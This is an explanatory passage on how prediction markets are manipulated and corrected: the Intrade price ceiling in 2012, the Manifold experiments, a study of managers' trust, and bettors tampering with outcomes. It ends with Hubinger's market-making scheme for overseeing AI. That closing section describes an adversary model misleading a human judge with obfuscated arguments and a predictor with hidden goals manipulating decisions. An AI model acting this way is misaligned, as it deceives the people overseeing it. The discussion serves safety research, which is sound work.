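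The offers capped Obama's price on Intrade. On Betfair, a rival exchange, his price rose as results came in, while on Intrade it stayed near 70% for hours despite heavy trading. In the 90 minutes from 7:30 pm, the account spent more than $375,000 to keep it there. At about 9 pm, just as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to vote, the account withdrew its offers and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level.

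Anyone who looked at Betfair could see that the Intrade price was probably too low. But at 7:30 pm, a buyer needed more than $100,000 to push the price above the ceiling, and traders couldn't transfer new funds to Intrade quickly enough.

The pricing of the contracts made this harder. Each one paid $10, so at 70% the buyer of an Obama contract had to put up $7 and the seller only $3. Holding back $105,000 of correct bets therefore took about $45,000. In the earlier example, where a manipulator pushed 50% up to 80%, the corrector had to risk less than the manipulator (0.47b compared with 0.92b). Relative to the corrector, a manipulator needs less money ready to make a likely event look less certain than to make an uncertain event look likely.

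Rothschild and Sethi can't prove what the trader wanted. Someone who just expected Romney to win could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, though Betfair was harder for Americans to use. The trader might have been insuring investments that would lose value if Romney won, but the stock market's movements that autumn suggest this would not have worked. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader was trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout. The $7 million loss was small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on that presidential election.

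They doubt that any such plan succeeded, because people were already discussing the odd prices and could compare the two exchanges. Intrade's forecasts were also accurate over the whole campaign. This is surprising, since 87% of traders bet in only one direction, and traders willing to bet on either candidate accounted for 15% of the volume.

### Small pushes that lasted two months

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, a website with thousands of small markets, because a historical case can't show how the price would have moved without the manipulator. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in the first group and lowered it by five points in the second, and they left the third alone. Their bets contained no information, so a perfect market would have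 fully reversed the price changes.

| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets, in points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10.0 | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The gap after 60 days is very unlikely to be due to chance. In markets whose questions were still open at that point, traders had undone 41% of the push.

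Part of the explanation may be that correcting a price earned little. Manifold used play money that users could turn into charitable donations, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by five points. Under the platform's pricing formula, undoing a $2 push in a market near 50% earns about 10 cents on average. To earn it, a trader has to notice the error, be sure that the earlier bettor had no special information, and wait for the question to be settled.

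Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, pushing prices by four points. The pushes again had lasting effects over the six days the researchers could measure. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but there were too few markets to be sure. The average bet was still only $15.72, so a trader who corrected a price would typically have earned less than a dollar.

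Manipulation was harder in markets with more traders. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the manipulated price change in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, they had undone 37%. They had undone 47% when the same question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, compared with 23% for other questions. The evidence for that last difference is fairly weak, and these markets may have differed in other ways.

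A simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi helps to explain the Metaculus result. It models 11 traders who keep fixed opinions and dislike risk. When someone pushes the price from 50% to 55%, the traders reverse only about 40% of the change, because each is unwilling to bet enough to restore the old price. If they instead revise their opinions towards the price, they reverse less, and if they believe the price entirely, they reverse none of it, because nobody thinks it is wrong. An estimate from outside the market gives traders a reason to disagree with a false price.

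The experiment doesn't show that a manipulator could turn 20% into 80%. Small changes look plausible, while a large one might arouse suspicion and would offer a much larger profit to anyone who corrected it. On the other hand, Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and a determined manipulator could have made many.

### When people stop trusting a good price

Even an accurate price is useless if nobody acts on it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied managers who had to base a decision on a market that someone might be manipulating.

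In each round, one of three states was true, and eight traders exchanged three contracts, one for each state. Half of the traders could rule out one false state and the other half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. Four managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. A policy that fitted the true state earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost each of them 400, and keeping things as they were earned each 100. In about half of the rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

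In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether a round had manipulators. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was an even chance that it did.

| Round | Highest price pointed to the true state | Managers' votes for the right policy | Votes for a policy other than the one with the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 92.9% | 87.5% | 8.3% |
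| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95.2% | 71.4% | 11.3% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 53.1% | 30.4% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 46.9% | 21.4% |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices were as informative as when everyone knew the market was clean, and managers who always followed the highest price would have earned 374 on average. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. Suspicion did not cause all of that loss, since managers in clean markets also earned 9% less than they could have. The drop in votes for the right policy falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

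Some caution was reasonable when manipulators were present. Following the highest price is better than keeping the status quo only if the price is right more than 62.5% of the time, and the actual rate of 68% is not far above that. But many managers went further and voted for a policy contrary to what the prices indicated. They would have earned more by ignoring the market.

They could also have used the prices more selectively. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, the state with the highest price was the true one in 25 of 28 rounds with manipulators. Choo and colleagues calculate that two manipulators can make the false state look as likely as the true one, but not more likely if the other traders reason well. It was easier for manipulators to create doubt than a false belief, and the doubt was enough to spoil many decisions.

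### What has to be true for correction to work

Hanson's mechanism needs someone who knows the price is wrong. In the 2006 experiment, the traders together knew the answer and knew which way the manipulators were pushing. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, only the manipulator knew the answer. Most of the Manifold markets probably had traders who could have formed an opinion, but those traders had little reason to spend time on it.

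Informed traders also need enough money on the exchange in time to trade. On Intrade, traders could help break the ceiling by buying Obama contracts at $7. Each contract paid $10 that night, a return of 43% within hours, but the people who wanted to buy couldn't get their money there in time. A correction a day later comes too late if the manipulator only cares about turnout before the polls close.

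Outside estimates help traders see that a price is wrong, as Metaculus may have done, and help everyone else see which price to distrust, as Betfair did. This protection is weakest for questions that nobody else is forecasting, which are also the questions where a market's price is most valuable.

The last condition is whether decisions follow the price. If nobody acts on the price, a manipulator pays to distort it and gains nothing. If people act on it, the manipulator's possible gain depends on the value of the decision, while the cost depends on the size of the market. With b at $1,000, someone who would gain $1 million from a decision could push the price from 50% to 80% a thousand times for $223,000. Choo and colleagues found that manipulators earned more than 600 units on average, compared with the 250 they would have earned if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen the right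 policy.

An operator can respond by raising b, which makes every push more expensive and every correction more profitable. Making the push from 50% to 80% cost $1 million would require a b of about $4.5 million, and the operator could lose up to $3.1 million. That might be reasonable for a decision worth billions, but for a small question, a subsidy large enough to deter manipulation could cost more than the forecast is worth.

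### Changing the event instead of the price

All of this assumes that traders can't affect what they are betting on. If they can, the market may reward them for doing harm, and the reward is larger when the event is less expected. Suppose an event is priced at 5%, and a trader who can secretly cause it buys until the price is 95%, then causes it. With b at $1,000, that trader makes b × ln(0.95/0.05), or $2,944. If the price had started at 50%, the profit would have been $642.

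When a trader bets on a bad outcome and then causes it, no one can profit by correcting the price, because the price is right. The sabotage makes the market's forecast more accurate by making the outcome worse. The trader's incentive resembles that of a contestant who sabotages a rival to win a prize, except that the trader needs no rival and can bet on any outcome.

Some outcomes take almost no effort to change. Before a call with investors in October 2025, people bet on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, would use. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the bets and read out a list of the words, and so decided who won. Armstrong described this as a spontaneous joke, and there is no evidence that he had placed a bet.

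Other cases involve the information used to settle a bet. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that someone had altered the Institute for the Study of War's online map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance at Myrnohrad, just before a bet on the town was due to be settled using the map. The institute said the edit was unauthorised but did not say that betting was the motive. In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. The sensor had recorded sudden jumps on days when people were betting on the highest temperature in Paris.

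The outcome of a prediction market can also depend on a reporter's account. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Gamblers who stood to lose money pressed Fabian to change the report, and some made death threats.

In these cases, each bet depended on a single source. If a market used the median of three thermometers, a cheat would have to tamper with at least two. This makes tampering harder, but it works only for facts that several people can measure independently, and it does not stop a bettor who can cause the event itself.

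### Overseeing AI by market making

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a variant of debate based on prediction markets. *AI safety via market making* describes two AI models and a human. For each question, training repeats three steps:

1. The first model, the predictor, states what the human will believe about the question at the end of the process.
2. The second model, the adversary, shows the human a piece of text meant to make the human's belief as different as possible from that prediction.
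3. The predictor updates its prediction, and the process continues until the prediction stops changing.

Suppose the predictor estimates that the human will be 80% sure a program is safe to run. The adversary points out a flaw, and the human's confidence drops to 10%. The predictor learns to predict this drop. If the flaw is harmless, the adversary can now earn a reward by explaining why. Once no argument can move the human away from the prediction, users can skip the arguments and ask the predictor.

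The predictor corresponds to the market price, and the adversary to a trader who profits by moving it. Unlike Bob in the Google DeepMind experiment, the adversary isn't always rewarded for rejecting an answer. If a misleading argument raises the human's estimate from 50% to 80%, a later argument that brings it back to 50% earns the same reward, so there is an incentive to correct errors, as there is in a market.

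Under Hanson's rule, a trader who pushes a price away from the truth and then back again makes nothing. But under this rule, an adversary that misled the human by 30 points and then corrected the error would be rewarded twice. The design therefore needs an adversary that considers only its next reward, which training won't necessarily produce. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, treats this short-sightedness as one of the method's main intended advantages.

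The proposal also requires the adversary to find the flaw in a misleading argument and explain it to the human. Obfuscated arguments would cause the same problem as in debate. If the human believes one and the adversary can't find its error, the prediction settles on the false belief.

An ordinary prediction market eventually exposes a mistaken forecast, because the event happens or it doesn't. When a human's final belief settles the bet instead, the adversary's whole task is to change that belief, which would count as interference in an ordinary market. A predictor could be perfectly accurate about what a deceived person will think. Developers could test the method on questions whose answers they already know, but success there would not guarantee success on questions that nobody can check.

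The human also needs some basis for disagreeing with the predictor. In the simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, traders who believed the price entirely never corrected it. Similarly, a human who accepts the prediction would leave the adversary no disagreement to use.

This conflicts with one way to make the method more powerful, which is to let the human ask the predictor smaller questions. Suppose the human has to judge the sum of a long list but can add only two numbers. The predictor gives the sum of each half, and the human adds them. If the predictor is already right about all shorter lists, no argument can convince the human of a wrong total, so by induction the predictor learns to be right about lists of any length. In theory, the same reasoning covers every problem a computer can solve, which is more than the NEXP problems that debate with cross-examination can settle. But the human has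 to trust the predictor's sums for the halves, and if those are wrong and the human can't tell, the error carries over into the total.

Finally, people would act on the predictor's answers, which is when manipulation is most rewarding. A predictor trained only to be accurate has no stake in those decisions, but one that had picked up goals of its own during training would. Hubinger acknowledges that the proposal doesn't solve this problem. It sets a target for training, but developers would still need other tools, such as inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that the resulting model actually pursues that target.
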